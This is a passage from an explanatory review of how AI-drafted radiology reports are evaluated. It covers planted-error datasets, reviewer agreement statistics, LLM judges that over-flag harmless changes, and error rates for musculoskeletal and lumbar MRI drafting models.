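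The most detailed record of radiologists applying the test to CT reports is MetricEval-BodyCT, a dataset that Corbière and colleagues built to check automatic scores. They started with reports on 100 CT studies from several US centres, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each report three times, planting errors according to a plan, to produce 300 candidate reports. Of these, 16 had no planted errors, 84 had one or two, 100 had three or four, and 100 had five to seven. Every planted error was meant to be clinically significant.

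Two of four board-certified radiologists compared each candidate report with the original, without knowing which errors the researchers had planted. They logged each error's type, its line and whether it was significant. In 32 readings of the 16 candidates with no planted errors, they logged only three errors, none of them significant. On the other candidates, the number of errors they logged averaged 70% to 84% of the number planted.

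Of the 1,582 errors in the log, 57% were hallucinations, meaning findings that were not in the original report. Another 14% were certainty errors and 9% were omissions. Wrong severity, location, comparison, measurement and characterization made up 2% to 6% each. Because the researchers chose which errors to plant, these shares don't measure how often drafting systems make each type of error on their own. For example, the researchers planned invented findings rather than omissions for normal studies, which raised the share of hallucinations.

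The radiologists marked only 29% of the logged errors as significant, although the plan had called for all of them to be significant. They rated 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, which the researchers attribute to added findings often being benign. An extra kidney cyst would be one example.

Hallucinations were about as likely to be clinically significant as other errors. The share that was significant was 29% both for hallucinations and for all errors, so the other types, including certainty errors and omissions, must together have averaged about 29% too. The published percentages don't show which of those types were significant more often than average. Body region made more difference, since the radiologists marked 35% of the errors in chest reports as significant and 24% of those in abdominal reports.

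The gap between how significant the errors were meant to be and how radiologists judged them is a reason for caution about studies that plant errors and assume they matter. The gap may also reflect the radiologists' own habits, because they disagree more about which errors are significant than about which errors exist.

### Checking the automatic verdicts

The 60-study check of the method by Corbière and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used drafts from real models and normal templates, and one of three radiologists reviewed each study. Of the 100 errors the method had labeled significant, the radiologists kept 75, changed 21 to insignificant, and judged 4 not to be errors. They also raised 10 errors from insignificant to significant and added 3 significant errors that the method had not recorded, for a corrected total of 88.

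Most of the excess came from abdominal CT, where the radiologists kept 43 of 61 significant calls, compared with 23 of 28 for chest CT and 9 of 11 for chest X-rays. The method's count was within one error of the corrected count in 53 of the 60 studies. The method is therefore a fair guide to which drafts are worse, but it somewhat overstates the number of significant errors. The true agreement is probably lower than these figures because the radiologists saw each of the method's decisions before judging it.

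Planted errors gave a similar result. On MetricEval-BodyCT the method found 1.15 significant errors per report, while the radiologists logged 0.77.

### Language models treat harmless changes as errors

Simpler methods ask a language model directly whether an error matters. *ReEvalMed* provides 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports for testing this, 200 with a significant error and 200 with a harmless difference. A language model made the pairs by rewriting reports, changing one thing at a time. Clinicians checked every pair, and each comes with an explanation.

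Older scores, which mostly measure how similar two texts are, did badly. One of them, BERTScore, gave an average of 97 out of 100 to the reports with significant errors and 93 to the harmless rewrites. The design of the test made this more likely, because the researchers kept most of the surrounding text in the significant pairs, leaving a single changed word among many identical ones, and often trimmed it in the harmless pairs. But real drafts can also have one wrong word in an otherwise accurate report.

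*Beyond Scalar Scores* tested eight language models as judges on the same 400 pairs. The table shows five of them and a version of CRIMSON that runs on a small medical model.

| Judge | Significant errors recognised | Harmless changes accepted as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% |
| Lingshu-32B | 99.5% | 64.0% |
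| Hulu-Med-32B | 100% | 23.0% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |

A judge that called every change significant would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, so Hulu-Med's perfect detection means little. Of the eight models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well in both columns. CRIMSON's figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose its cut-off score using the same 400 pairs.

Asking the models to list the differences first and then judge each one did not reliably help. GPT-5.1 accepted more of the harmless changes (69.5%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 84.0% to 51.0% and Lingshu from 64.0% to 5.5%. Training small models on 4,000 further pairs worked better. A 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma improved from 49.0% to 75.5% on one score and from 9.0% to 80.0% on the other, about level with CRIMSON.

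These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better judges. However, when Corbière and colleagues ran their own method with eight language models, it did not perform clearly better with the recent GPT-6 Astra than with much smaller open models.

An audit that relies on an over-strict judge will report too many significant errors. In another experiment, Corbière and colleagues asked Gemma 4 for the number of clinically significant errors in each MetricEval-BodyCT report, without giving it tiers or matching rules. It counted 2.40 on average, while the radiologists had logged 0.77 significant errors per reading and 2.64 errors of any kind, so the model was in effect counting nearly every error as significant. A published rate of "significant" errors means little unless readers know who or what judged significance.

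### Which errors matter most, and for which question

No study described here followed patients to see which errors harmed them, so any ranking rests on the rules above and on radiologists' judgement. By those standards, the worst errors reverse the answer on a serious finding, and a false all-clear is the most obvious example. Reversals also seem to be common. Corbière and colleagues counted 1,490 reversals of normal and abnormal in 1,549 chest CT reports drafted by NV-Reason-CT, more than any other major error in a matched finding.

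Missing a treatable finding is nearly as bad, and so is inventing a diagnosis that leads to surgery or further tests, such as the torn ligament in the knee example. Location errors vary more in seriousness. Naming the wrong side or vertebra matters most before surgery, while putting a patch of atelectasis slightly in the wrong place would rarely change the patient's care. Errors of one step in severity or certainty, such as "mild" for "moderate", are usually minor.

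The reason for the examination can move an error up or down this order, mainly when the error concerns a negative statement. Under Corbière and colleagues' rules, a pneumothorax is critical whatever the reason for the scan, unless it is expected, as with a small pneumothorax when a chest tube is already in place. But "no pneumothorax" is critical only if the doctor was worried about one, for example after an injury, and is routine in a screening examination.

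The significance of a borderline abnormality also depends on the clinical question. A 4 mm lung nodule on CT is normally routine, but the size limit doesn't apply if the doctor ordered the scan to follow up a nodule. Age can matter as well. Baharoon and colleagues give calcium in the wall of the aorta a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old, because doctors expect it at that age, but in a 25-year-old it may count as a finding that changes management.

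Suppose the knee draft had also left out "no fracture". The patient had twisted the knee, so the doctor wanted to know whether it was fractured. If an acute fracture is urgent, so is the omission, and the number of significant errors rises from three or four to four or five. If the patient had instead come because of years of aching, the omission would not add to the count. Reviewers can't tell these two cases apart unless they see the reason for the examination.

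## When reviewers disagree

Two radiologists given the same draft, reference and reason for the examination can still log different errors. They tend to agree more on whether an error exists than on whether it is clinically significant. When Corbière and colleagues had pairs of radiologists read the altered CT reports in MetricEval-BodyCT, agreement was 0.69 for the total number of errors per report but only 0.40 for the number of significant errors. Both figures are Kendall's tau-b, a measure of agreement for counts and rankings.

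### How tau-b and kappa work

Tau-b shows whether two reviewers rank reports in the same order. For every pair of reports, the researcher checks whether both reviewers found more errors in the same one. The formula is

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T1) × (C + D + T2))

C is the number of pairs that the reviewers put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T1 is the number of pairs to which only the first reviewer gave equal counts, and T2 is the same for the second reviewer. The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

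Suppose the first reviewer logs 0, 1, 2 and 4 errors in four drafts, and the second logs 1, 1, 3 and 2. The reviewers rank four of the six pairs of drafts in the same order. They rank the third and fourth drafts in opposite orders, and the second reviewer gives the first two drafts equal counts. Tau-b is (4 − 1) / √(5 × 6), or 0.55.

Two reviewers can have a high tau-b and still report very different error rates. If one logged exactly twice as many errors as the other in every draft, tau-b would still be 1. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method that uses a language model to list and count errors, found that any two of the six radiologists who built ReXVal differed by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report, when the average count was only 1.17.

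Kappa is for categories, such as whether a draft has a significant error or not. It corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, two reviewers judge 100 drafts. One flags 20 as having a significant error, the other flags 25, and both flag the same 12.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer does not flag | Total |
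|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First reviewer does not flag | 13 | 67 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 12 + 67 = 79 drafts. If each had flagged the same number of drafts at random, they would both have flagged about 5 (20% of 25) and both passed about 60 (80% of 75), so chance agreement is 65%. Kappa is therefore (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.40.

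Kappa also depends on how common the errors are. Suppose the reviewers had flagged 11 and 14 drafts, with only 2 in common. They would still agree on 79 of the 100 drafts, but kappa would be only 0.04, because two people who rarely flag anything agree on most drafts by chance. *TransXplainRRG* (2026), which presents a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, includes real examples of this problem. In a task limited to abnormal findings, two radiologists gave the same error grade 79% of the time, but kappa was low because most of the grades were "no error". In a safety assessment, they gave every case the same label, so chance agreement was also 100% and kappa was undefined because its denominator was zero.

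When the same two radiologists sorted whole drafts by risk, they chose the same category 55% of the time. Kappa was 0.30, and a weighted version that gives partial credit for choosing nearby categories was 0.45. Kappa is hard to interpret without the percentage agreement and the number of cases in each category.

### What radiologists agree on

In RadPref, a set of 100 chest X-ray cases by Baharoon and colleagues, three chest radiologists marked the errors in two candidate reports per case. As with the CT reports, they agreed less on significant errors (average tau-b 0.77) than on all errors (0.89).

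Agreement also varies by type of error. On MetricEval-BodyCT it was 0.82 for invented findings and for measurements, 0.66 for omissions and for locations, 0.59 for certainty and 0.58 for severity. This makes sense because a reviewer can look up whether a kidney cyst is in the reference but has to judge whether "probable" differs enough from "likely" to count.

Two features of the CT set may widen the gap between reviewers' agreement on total errors and their agreement on significant errors. Significant errors were few, so changing one verdict has more effect on the ranking by significant errors. The researchers also planted many more errors in some reports than in others, which makes the reports easy to rank by total errors. Agreement between the number of planted errors and the radiologists' counts was 0.70, about the same as agreement among the radiologists.

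Agreement on whether an error exists depends on having a written reference. In the study for *RadRef*, two radiologists without one checked 200 chest X-ray reports against the images. Half were AI drafts and half were the original radiologists' reports on the same X-rays. When the researchers ranked the two reports on each X-ray by the number of omissions, tau-b between the readers was 0.39. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.69 for CT, because it covers only one pair of reports per image, but it suggests that radiologists agree much less when each has to decide what the image shows.

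The same study also reported the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in error counts comes from real differences between the reports. It was 0.21 for a single reader, so about four-fifths of the variation came from the readers and chance. Averaging the two readers' counts raised it to 0.35. By the standard formula for averaging readers, reaching 0.8 would take about 15 readers, and most audits have two to four.

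### Turning several opinions into one rate

In the invented example, the reviewers disagree on 21 of the 100 drafts. The published error rate depends on what the researchers do with those 21.

| Rule | Drafts with a significant error |
|---|---|
| Either reviewer flags the draft | 33% |
| Both reviewers flag the draft | 12% |
| The reviewers discuss the disputed drafts | Between 12% and 33% |
| A senior radiologist decides the disputed drafts | Between 12% and 33% |
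| Average over all 200 ratings | 22.5% |

**Discussion** between reviewers is simple and often corrects plain mistakes, such as an overlooked line. Lee and colleagues used it for their acceptability ratings. But the final figure doesn't show how many drafts the reviewers disagreed on or who gave way. If a junior reviewer usually defers to a senior one, the consensus is close to one person's opinion.

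**A senior adjudicator** makes that dependence on one person explicit. An adjudicator who flags readily would bring the rate in the example close to 33%, and a lenient one would bring it close to 12%. Adjudicators usually see only the disputed drafts, so they do not catch errors that both reviewers missed. The knee MRI challenge's organisers released only the adjudicated labels, so outsiders cannot tell which knees the radiologists disagreed about.

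A majority vote needs at least three reviewers. It gives a 2–1 split the same weight as a unanimous verdict, and it drops any error that only one reviewer noticed, even if that reviewer was right.

Some studies count a report as having a clinically significant error if at least half of the reviewers flag one. With two reviewers, one flag is enough. The result also depends on the number of reviewers, even when the draft and the reviewers' standard stay the same. If 30% of radiologists would flag a borderline error, the chance that the draft is counted is 51% with two reviewers, 22% with three and 35% with four.

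Researchers can also drop the disputed cases. In 100 cases, Ostmeier and colleagues asked two radiologists which of two AI-written reports on the same X-ray they preferred, then excluded the cases where the radiologists disagreed. The 30 scenarios for testing CRIMSON likewise required unanimous rankings. This gives an undisputed answer key, but it removes the hardest cases, so a scoring method that does well on the rest may do worse in ordinary use.

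The last option is to keep every rating. Lim and colleagues did this with their three readers' ratings. They used a mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

log-odds of a bad rating = effect of the report's source + adjustment for the reader + adjustment for the X-ray

Each report's source is one of the five AI models or the original radiologist. The reader adjustment accounts for readers who give more bad ratings to every source, and the X-ray adjustment accounts for images that are hard for every source. This keeps every reader's ratings and makes the comparison between sources fairer.

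The model gives each reader a single adjustment for all sources, so it can't correct for a reader who is strict with only one. The reader who marked down MedGemma's list-like reports for clarity would therefore lower MedGemma's result. The percentages also don't show how many drafts were bad. AIRead's 76 ratings of 3b, out of 1,434, could come from as few as 26 patients' drafts if the readers always agreed, or as many as 76 if they never did, which is 5% to 16% of the patients.

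### The knee MRI with two reviewers

The draft for the hypothetical knee MRI has four errors if the meniscal tear on the wrong side counts as one error. Suppose two reviewers both find all four, and both mark the meniscal error and the ligament tear the draft invented as significant. The first reviewer also marks the missed cartilage defect, because it could explain the patient's pain. The second reviewer thinks the surgeon will see the cartilage anyway when operating on the meniscus, and instead marks the missed sprain, because the patient might need a brace.

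Each reviewer marks three of the four errors as significant, so their counts match, but they agree on only two of the errors. An audit would report four significant errors if it counted those marked by either reviewer, and two if it counted only those marked by both. Tau-b on the counts can't reveal this kind of disagreement, so an audit should also compare the reviewers' verdicts error by error.

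### Automatic scorers and the human ceiling

Agreement between radiologists is often treated as the upper limit for automatic scorers, on the grounds that software can't be expected to agree with radiologists more than they agree with one another. The table shows tau-b between radiologists, and between radiologists and three scorers. Corbière and colleagues, who developed RadMatch, compiled these figures, partly from earlier papers.

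| Reports | Errors counted | Between radiologists | RadMatch | CRIMSON | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal (chest X-ray) | All | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| RadPref (chest X-ray) | All | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| RadPref (chest X-ray) | Significant | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | All | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | Significant | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

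RadMatch comes close to the radiologists on ReXVal and slightly exceeds them on the significant errors in CT reports, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. It is clearly below them on the other three rows. Individual radiologists' counts vary partly at random, so a scorer that applies the same rules every time can agree with each radiologist better than the radiologists agree with each other. RadMatch's higher CT result therefore doesn't mean that it judges significance better than a radiologist.

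The ReXVal result is less impressive than it looks. Ostmeier and colleagues report agreement between experts of 0.81, but also ranges of 0.41 to 0.60 and 0.48 to 0.64, apparently for counts split by error type. The table's 0.63 for GREEN is for its score, which combines correct findings and errors. GREEN's plain error count had already reached 0.79 in 2024, and asking Gemma 4 for a count, without tiers or matching rules, reached 0.81.

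Even a report's word count had a tau-b of 0.59 with the radiologists' error counts on ReXVal. *RadRef* suggests this happens because researchers usually pool reports on different patients. Some X-rays have more to get wrong, so a scorer can do well partly by identifying those X-rays. When the *RadRef* researchers compared only reports on the same X-ray, CRIMSON scored 0.48 and GREEN 0.40. They counted only false findings and omissions, so pooling may not explain the whole drop.

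Automatic scorers' ratings of clinical significance also differ from radiologists'. Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON's severity labels with those of three radiologists, for errors that both the radiologist and CRIMSON had found. CRIMSON's labels matched the first radiologist's 82% of the time, the second's 81% and the third's 75%, and most of the differences were between neighbouring grades.

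Scores can also depend on which language model the scorer uses. On the same 300 CT reports, RadMatch found 2.20 errors per report with GPT-6 Astra and 2.91 with GPT-4.1, although both versions ranked the reports about equally well. Two hospitals using different models could therefore publish different error rates for identical drafts.

### Judges beyond the chest X-ray

Most of these methods were designed for chest X-rays. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, tested them on RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging and 22 body regions. Experts scored each report in the test from 0 to 5. Across three underlying language models, CRIMSON's tau with the expert scores was 0.22 to 0.30 and GREEN's was 0.34 to 0.43. The researchers' own method, VERT, has a model give an overall accuracy score along with its error counts,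 and its tau was 0.43 to 0.45.

VERT did better on CT (0.56) and X-rays (0.53) than on MRI (0.46), and better on the spine (0.65) than on the upper limb (0.39). Some of these groups are small, with 36 X-ray reports and 46 upper-limb reports. Each report has only one expert score, so the test doesn't show how well two radiologists would agree. We therefore can't tell whether the low upper-limb result means that VERT scores those reports poorly or that they are hard for radiologists to score too.

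A scorer can rank reports fairly well and still get the number of errors wrong. Bologna and colleagues found that, on a set of chest X-ray reports, most of the combinations they tested counted too many significant errors when radiologists had logged fewer than six, and too few when radiologists had logged more. They also planted errors in RaTE-Eval reports, and the scorers found most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. An audit that relied on these scorers would therefore underestimate omissions in the worst drafts.

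More elaborate judges did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts was 0.45 on a low reasoning setting and 0.20 on a high one. A smaller model trained on RaTE-Eval reports reached 0.58 on that collection, the best result in the study, but only 0.19 on the chest X-ray set. Simple judges can also fall short. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap, simple judge and found that RadMatch agreed better with experts on significant errors in both of its datasets.

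### Whether to resolve disagreements

Some disagreement is informative. If two competent radiologists differ on whether a faint line is a fracture, the case may be unclear, and a single verdict would hide that from the referring doctor and from anyone judging the draft. Ostmeier and colleagues found some support for this when they asked their two radiologists how confident they were in each preference. GREEN's choices matched the radiologists' more often when confidence was high. The researchers also suggest that some of the randomness in error counts comes from uncertainty in the task itself.

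But disagreement also comes from the reviewers. One of the six ReXVal radiologists differed from three of the others by more than one significant error per report, while those three differed from one another by only 0.5 to 0.7. That radiologist differed from the group average mainly on false findings, which looks like a personal threshold rather than a run of unclear cases. For part of the *RadRef* analysis, the researchers had to reconcile the readers' marks with the written instructions, so some of the differences were about the rules. Publishing every disagreement as if it reflected a difficult image would be misleading.

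Disputes about whether a finding is present also need different treatment from disputes about whether an error is clinically significant. A better scan, follow-up or an experienced adjudicator can often establish whether a meniscus is torn, so resolving that kind of dispute usually makes the audit more accurate. Whether a missed sprain matters may depend on the surgeon, the patient and local practice. Forcing reviewers to agree on significance adds little, and their disagreement is useful information for a hospital deciding how much risk to accept.

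An audit can do both by publishing the counts from before and after it settles disputes. In the invented example, it would report that both reviewers flagged 12 drafts, only one flagged another 21 and neither flagged 67, then give the final rate and the rule used to reach it. Having each reviewer mark some of the same drafts again a few weeks later would also help explain disagreements. A reviewer who changes many verdicts is inconsistent or looking at unclear cases. If both reviewers repeat their own verdicts but still differ from each other, they are applying different standards.

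## Error rates in musculoskeletal drafts

The most direct error rate for musculoskeletal drafts comes from Lee and colleagues' November 2026 study of MSK-LLaVA. Two musculoskeletal radiologists rated the model's drafts for 100 emergency examinations, first separately and then by consensus. They accepted 57 drafts as written and 24 more after minor revision. Another 8 needed major revision, and 11 were unacceptable. In the unacceptable drafts, the radiologists found 5 missed fractures, 4 false fractures, 1 missed dislocation and 1 fracture on the wrong side.

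Lee and colleagues did not count clinically significant errors separately. All the errors in that list could change treatment, so the rate is probably at least 11%. If every draft that needed major revision also had a significant error, the rate would be 19%. Because the sample is small, the 11% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 19%.

The study has no human baseline, but *CXR-LLaVA*, a chest X-ray study, used the same four ratings for radiologists' own reports. Reviewers accepted 54% of those reports as written and 84% with at most minor revision, and they rejected 12%. MSK-LLaVA's figures are similar at 57%, 81% and 11%, but the comparison is rough because the images and reviewers were different.

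### What the fracture score conceals

Lee and colleagues also report a fracture F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines missed and false findings into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

In the 100 examinations, 35 patients had a fracture. MSK-LLaVA reported a fracture in 30 of them (true positives, TP), missed 5 (false negatives, FN), and reported a false one in 5 of the other 65 patients (false positives, FP). Its F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is therefore 60 / (60 + 5 + 5), or 0.86.

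The score is based on yes-or-no answers about fractures, so the draft with a fracture on the wrong side counts as correct, and errors elsewhere in the report don't affect the score. MSK-LLaVA was right about fractures in 90 drafts, but the radiologists accepted only 57 drafts as written, so at least 33 of the 90 needed changes.

F1 also falls when the finding is rarer. If only 5 of 100 patients had fractures, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an F1 of about 0.52.

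MSK-LLaVA did worse on most of the other findings the researchers checked. It missed 13 of 17 cases of soft-tissue swelling, 6 of 13 cases of arthritis and 2 of 4 dislocations, but it found all 8 cases of surgical hardware.

The table adds up the errors on all six findings (fracture, swelling, arthritis, hardware, low bone density and dislocation) in the same 100 examinations. The "fixed normal draft" is a hypothetical report that describes every patient as normal.

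| Drafts from | Findings missed | False findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSK-LLaVA | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 64 | 11 | 75 |
| MedGemma (27B) | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 65 | 13 | 78 |
| Fixed normal draft | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Fleming-VL (38B) | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 56 | 36 | 92 |
| MedDr (40B) | 66 | 39 | 105 |
| Lingshu (32B) | 51 | 81 | 132 |

Four of the seven comparison models made more errors than the fixed normal draft, and the other three made slightly fewer. Lingshu reported arthritis in 35 of the 87 patients without it, and Gemma 4 reported a dislocation in 17 of the 96 patients without one.

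The totals weight all errors equally, so missing mild swelling counts as much as missing a dislocation. The comparison also favours MSK-LLaVA, which had been trained on this hospital's reports, while the other models received no extra training. Lee and colleagues tested only models they could run inside the hospital, because its rules barred sending radiographs to services such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

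On 116 emergency examinations from a second hospital, MSK-LLaVA found 45 of 47 fractures and reported 5 false ones, for an F1 of 0.93. The radiologists did not rate those drafts for acceptability, so here too the rest of the text may contain errors that the higher F1 does not reflect.

### Three physicians with and without MSK-LLaVA

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the drafts help doctors who are not radiologists. Three physicians, each with less than a year of emergency department experience, read the 116 examinations from the second hospital twice, at least three weeks apart. In one session they had only the radiographs and the patient's age and sex, and in the other they also had MSK-LLaVA's draft and a heatmap from a separate fracture classifier. For each examination, the researchers randomly chose which session came first.

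| Fracture readings, three physicians combined | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.2% | 94.3% |
| Fractures missed | 33 of 141 | 8 of 141 |
| False fractures | 8 of 207 | 12 of 207 |
| Median time per examination | 38 seconds | 31 seconds |

With AI, the physicians missed far fewer fractures and reported slightly more false ones, though the increase in false ones could easily be due to chance. MSK-LLaVA alone was right about fractures in 94.0% of these examinations, about the same accuracy as the physicians with AI.

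The physicians also seem to have copied some of MSK-LLaVA's errors. The model wrongly reported low bone density in 10 of 113 patients. The physicians made this error in 6 of 339 readings without AI and in 21 with it. But with AI they found all three real cases, which they had missed without it.

The study can't separate the effect of the drafts from that of the heatmaps. It also doesn't show how radiologists would use the drafts, since radiologists would probably miss fewer fractures unaided.

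### Fluent drafts of lumbar spine MRI reports

MSK-LLaVA's training and test data leave out the spine. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested five families of models, including ChatGPT-5.0, MedGemma and the chest X-ray model MAIRA-2, on MRI scans of the lower back. By default, each model received a single slice through the middle of the spine, while radiologists read several series in at least two planes.

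In a comparison with radiologists' reports for 515 patients, MedGemma-27B's drafts had a BERTScore of 91.6 out of 100, and ChatGPT-5.0's scored 91.1. MAIRA-2's scored 89.7, even though its draft for one lumbar MRI described clear lungs and a normal heart. That draft also reported a severe compression fracture that the radiologist's report did not mention. Every model had low scores on measures of exact word overlap.

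To test the scoring itself, Palau and colleagues made controlled changes to reference reports. Reversing a finding, such as changing "disc herniation is present" to "no disc herniation is present", lowered BERTScore by 6.6%. Moving a finding to another disc lowered it by 5.3%. Harmless changes to the structure, such as adding standard headings, lowered it by 11.5%.

Paraphrasing also lowered it by 6.6%, but some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning. In one example, the researchers replaced "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion", which radiologists classify as a form of herniation, not a bulge.

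The researchers then asked the models which discs had each type of abnormality. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 50% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models rarely reported abnormalities in the upper discs. At L4–L5, the second-lowest disc, they found 70% to 85% of abnormalities but recognized only 30% to 40% of normal discs as normal. Wear is most common in the lowest discs, so the models seem to have based their answers on what lumbar reports usually contain.

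Similarly, for one patient, both ChatGPT-5.0 and MedGemma-27B reported narrowing of the nerve openings on both sides of the spine, but a slice through the middle does not show these openings. The radiologist's report did mention pressure on the nerve canals, so a reviewer who compared only the texts might accept the models' finding even though neither model could have based it on the image.

With a small dataset, further training MedGemma-4B on findings for each disc improved its scores, but training it directly on report text made them worse. After training on report text, the model sometimes referred to discs that do not exist, such as "L6–L7".

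### Disc-level heatmaps

As a remedy, Palau and colleagues trained a separate network to mark suspicious discs on the image. The network takes three slices and produces six maps, one for each disc from T12–L1 to L5–S1. It first learns to locate each disc, then to highlight where an abnormality would appear, such as the back edge of a disc for a herniation.

The researchers had no hand-drawn outlines of abnormalities, so they built the training targets from radiologists' grades for each disc. They combined the six maps into a coloured overlay and gave it to the drafting model with the original image. When MedGemma wrote reports, it received a text summary of the heatmap instead.

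The table shows how the heatmap changed MedGemma-27B's results when the researchers asked the model to list the abnormal discs. The last two columns are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

| Disc | Sensitivity, image only | Sensitivity, with heatmap | Specificity, image only | Specificity, with heatmap | Balanced accuracy, image only | Balanced accuracy, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
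| T12–L1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| L1–L2 | 2.1% | 22.6% | 100.0% | 88.8% | 51.1% | 55.7% |
| L2–L3 | 1.8% | 17.0% | 100.0% | 88.3% | 50.9% | 52.7% |
| L3–L4 | 1.5% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 17.5% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| L4–L5 | 73.9% | 100.0% | 34.4% | 13.4% | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| L5–S1 | 83.7% | 31.3% | 29.2% | 62.9% | 56.5% | 47.1% |

The heatmap raised the model's sensitivity in the upper discs, which Palau and colleagues emphasise. Specificity was largely maintained at L1–L2 and L2–L3, as they describe, but at L3–L4 the model went from correctly identifying every normal disc to identifying fewer than one in five. Balanced accuracy averaged over the six discs barely changed, from 52.2% to 52.4%. The heatmap mostly changed which discs the model called abnormal, without making it much better at telling abnormal from normal.

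The heatmaps may still help a radiologist directly by showing which disc the network marked as suspicious, so the radiologist can check it on the scan. The benchmark did not test this use. Its results come from automatic scores and disc grades, so they do not include a rate of clinically significant errors per draft.

### Lumbar reports written without the images

A second lumbar MRI study had a more favourable result, but its model was given no scans. *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?* (Zanardo, Albano and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 reports by ChatGPT-4o with 104 by five radiologists at a hospital in Milan. The researchers made up clinical scenarios, gave ChatGPT-4o the clinical details, imaging technique and findings for each one, and had it turn the findings into a report.

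A radiologist, two radiology residents, a general practitioner and an orthopaedic surgeon rated the reports without knowing who had written them. The radiologist and the residents scored several aspects of quality from 1 to 5 and consistently rated the human reports higher. For example, the radiologist's median score for the impression was 4 for the human reports and 2 for ChatGPT-4o's.

Zanardo and colleagues found no clinically false statements in the 21 AI reports. This result does not measure how well the model reads MRI scans, because the researchers gave it the findings. The raters did not see any scans either, and judged the accuracy of an impression by whether the report was coherent and detailed. Even for the writing task, finding no errors in 21 reports is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

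The raters also guessed which reports came from AI, and were right between 65.6% and 94.4% of the time. But a rater who attributed every report to a radiologist would have been right 83.2% of the time, and only two raters, the radiologist and one resident, did better than that. The general practitioner attributed 39 of the 104 human reports to AI.

The human and AI reports also described different patients, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap in quality. The study is useful for comparing ChatGPT-4o's writing with radiologists', but not for estimating the model's error rate when it drafts from images.

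### What Harrison.Rad 1.5's developer measured

In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe a model that drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body. They work for its developer, Harrison.ai, which built several of the tests used to evaluate it. The model is not cleared for clinical use.

Its best musculoskeletal result is 88.8% accuracy on 3,768 multiple-choice questions, compared with 76.6% for GPT-5.4. Language models wrote the questions from real cases, and radiologists reviewed them. Choosing from a list is easier than drafting a report, because the options already name the possible findings.

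Harrison.Rad 1.5 did less well when it had to answer in its own words, scoring 64.8% on 10,245 musculoskeletal questions from the company's own data. Software scored the answers by comparing their findings with those in the reference. A second version, which the company uses for tasks such as report drafting, scored 47.6% on the same questions.

The lower score may partly reflect the scoring method. In one example from another test, the reference answer was that a stent had migrated. The model answered that the stent had slipped out of position and described where it now lay, but the software marked this wrong because the word "migrated" was missing.

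Reviewers can also be too lenient. In one case, the reference report on a neck X-ray described the nerve openings on the left as clear, but the draft reported moderate narrowing there. The draft was still judged clinically acceptable, although a line-by-line audit would have counted the reversed finding as an error.

The company also simulated two British radiology examinations. In the older format, each sheet has 30 X-rays, about half of them normal, and a candidate needs 54 of 60 points to pass. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 24.3% of 70 sheets, and none of the other companies' models passed any. In the newer format, the report-drafting version passed 10 of 16 sheets. These sheets mix chest, bone and abdominal cases, so the pass rates are not specific to musculoskeletal work.

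In a test on a public fracture dataset, the model answered 90.2% of questions correctly, but its attention fell on the marked fracture in only 78.7% of cases. So in at least 11% of cases it answered correctly without its attention falling on the marked fracture. Mall and colleagues warn that attention maps are an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answers.

In one of the technical report's example cases, Harrison.Rad 1.5 identified a scaphoid fracture on a wrist X-ray, while GPT-5.4 described a soft-tissue mass and intact bones, and Claude Opus 4.7 reported a fracture of the wrong bone. A developer can choose which examples to show, so these cases illustrate possible errors but not how common they are.

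### Knee and shoulder drafts

Most of these results pool several joints. The MSK-LLaVA study includes knees, hips, shoulders and hands but combines their error counts, so a hospital can't use the counts to judge how well the model reads any one joint.

*MeniOmni* (2026) tests models on reports about meniscus injuries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on word overlap, with 27.2 to GPT-4o's 26.8. GPT-4o scored highest on a metric designed to measure clinical accuracy, with 52.4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 51.0. The models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current drafts.

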